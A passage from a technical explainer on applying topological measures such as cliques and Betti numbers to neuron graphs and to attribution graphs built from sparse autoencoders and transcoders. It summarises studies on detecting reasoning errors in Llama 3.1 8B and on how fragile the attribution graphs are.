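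The graph of neurons can also contain a loop that the graph of features lacks. Suppose one feature involves neurons a and b, and a later feature that depends on it involves c and d. The four connections from the first pair to the second form an unfilled loop, so β₁ = 1. The graph of features has no loop because it has only one connection.

Bleher had expected a neuron that represents several features to have many outgoing connections. In his handcrafted network, however, neuron E, which represents a single quadrant, belonged to more maximal cliques (cliques not contained in a larger one) than any other neuron, including the six that mix both coordinates. He also points out that whether a neuron represents one feature or several depends on the choice of features. A neuron that responds to x > 0 represents one feature if the features are the signs of x and y, but it would represent a mixture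 if they were defined along diagonal axes.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers can replace neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A transcoder also uses a few features from a large set, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. An attribution graph has a point for each feature active on a particular text, and its connections estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones.

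*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to detect mistakes in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. Its transcoders have 131,072 features per layer, but at most 128 are active at once, and it limits each graph to 4,096 features. It trains a classifier on properties such as the graph's density, how central its points are and how well connected it is. The classifier's AUC is 0.92 for arithmetic, 0.76 for logical expressions and 0.70 for word problems, compared with 0.76, 0.59 and 0.63 for the best other methods. The classifier also uses the strength of the features and the model's confidence in its answer, so these scores do not measure the value of the graph's shape alone.

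*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found a weaker pattern. It examined 57 language model failures, 23 of them through detailed graph analysis, and no single structural property divided them into clear groups.

Nobody appears to have published directed Betti numbers for attribution graphs or for circuits in language models. Many of these graphs are probably small enough for Flagser, since they have at most a few thousand features. But they are acyclic, so the directed flag complex would again have the same Betti numbers as the undirected one. Path homology could give different results.

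The connections in an attribution graph are also less reliable than those in a wiring diagram. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that keep only the 16 or 32 features with the highest scores at each token. In 74% to 89% of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer kept. When this happened, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the next layer. A standard attribution graph leaves out these changes because it holds the selection fixed. A clique in the graph might therefore disappear if someone switched off one of its features.

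Li also trained several autoencoders on the same language model from different seeds. When he transferred an attribution graph from one autoencoder to another, much of it was lost because some of its features scored just below the second autoencoder's cutoff. Two autoencoders could therefore give different Betti numbers for the same model, so comparing models would require several autoencoders for each.
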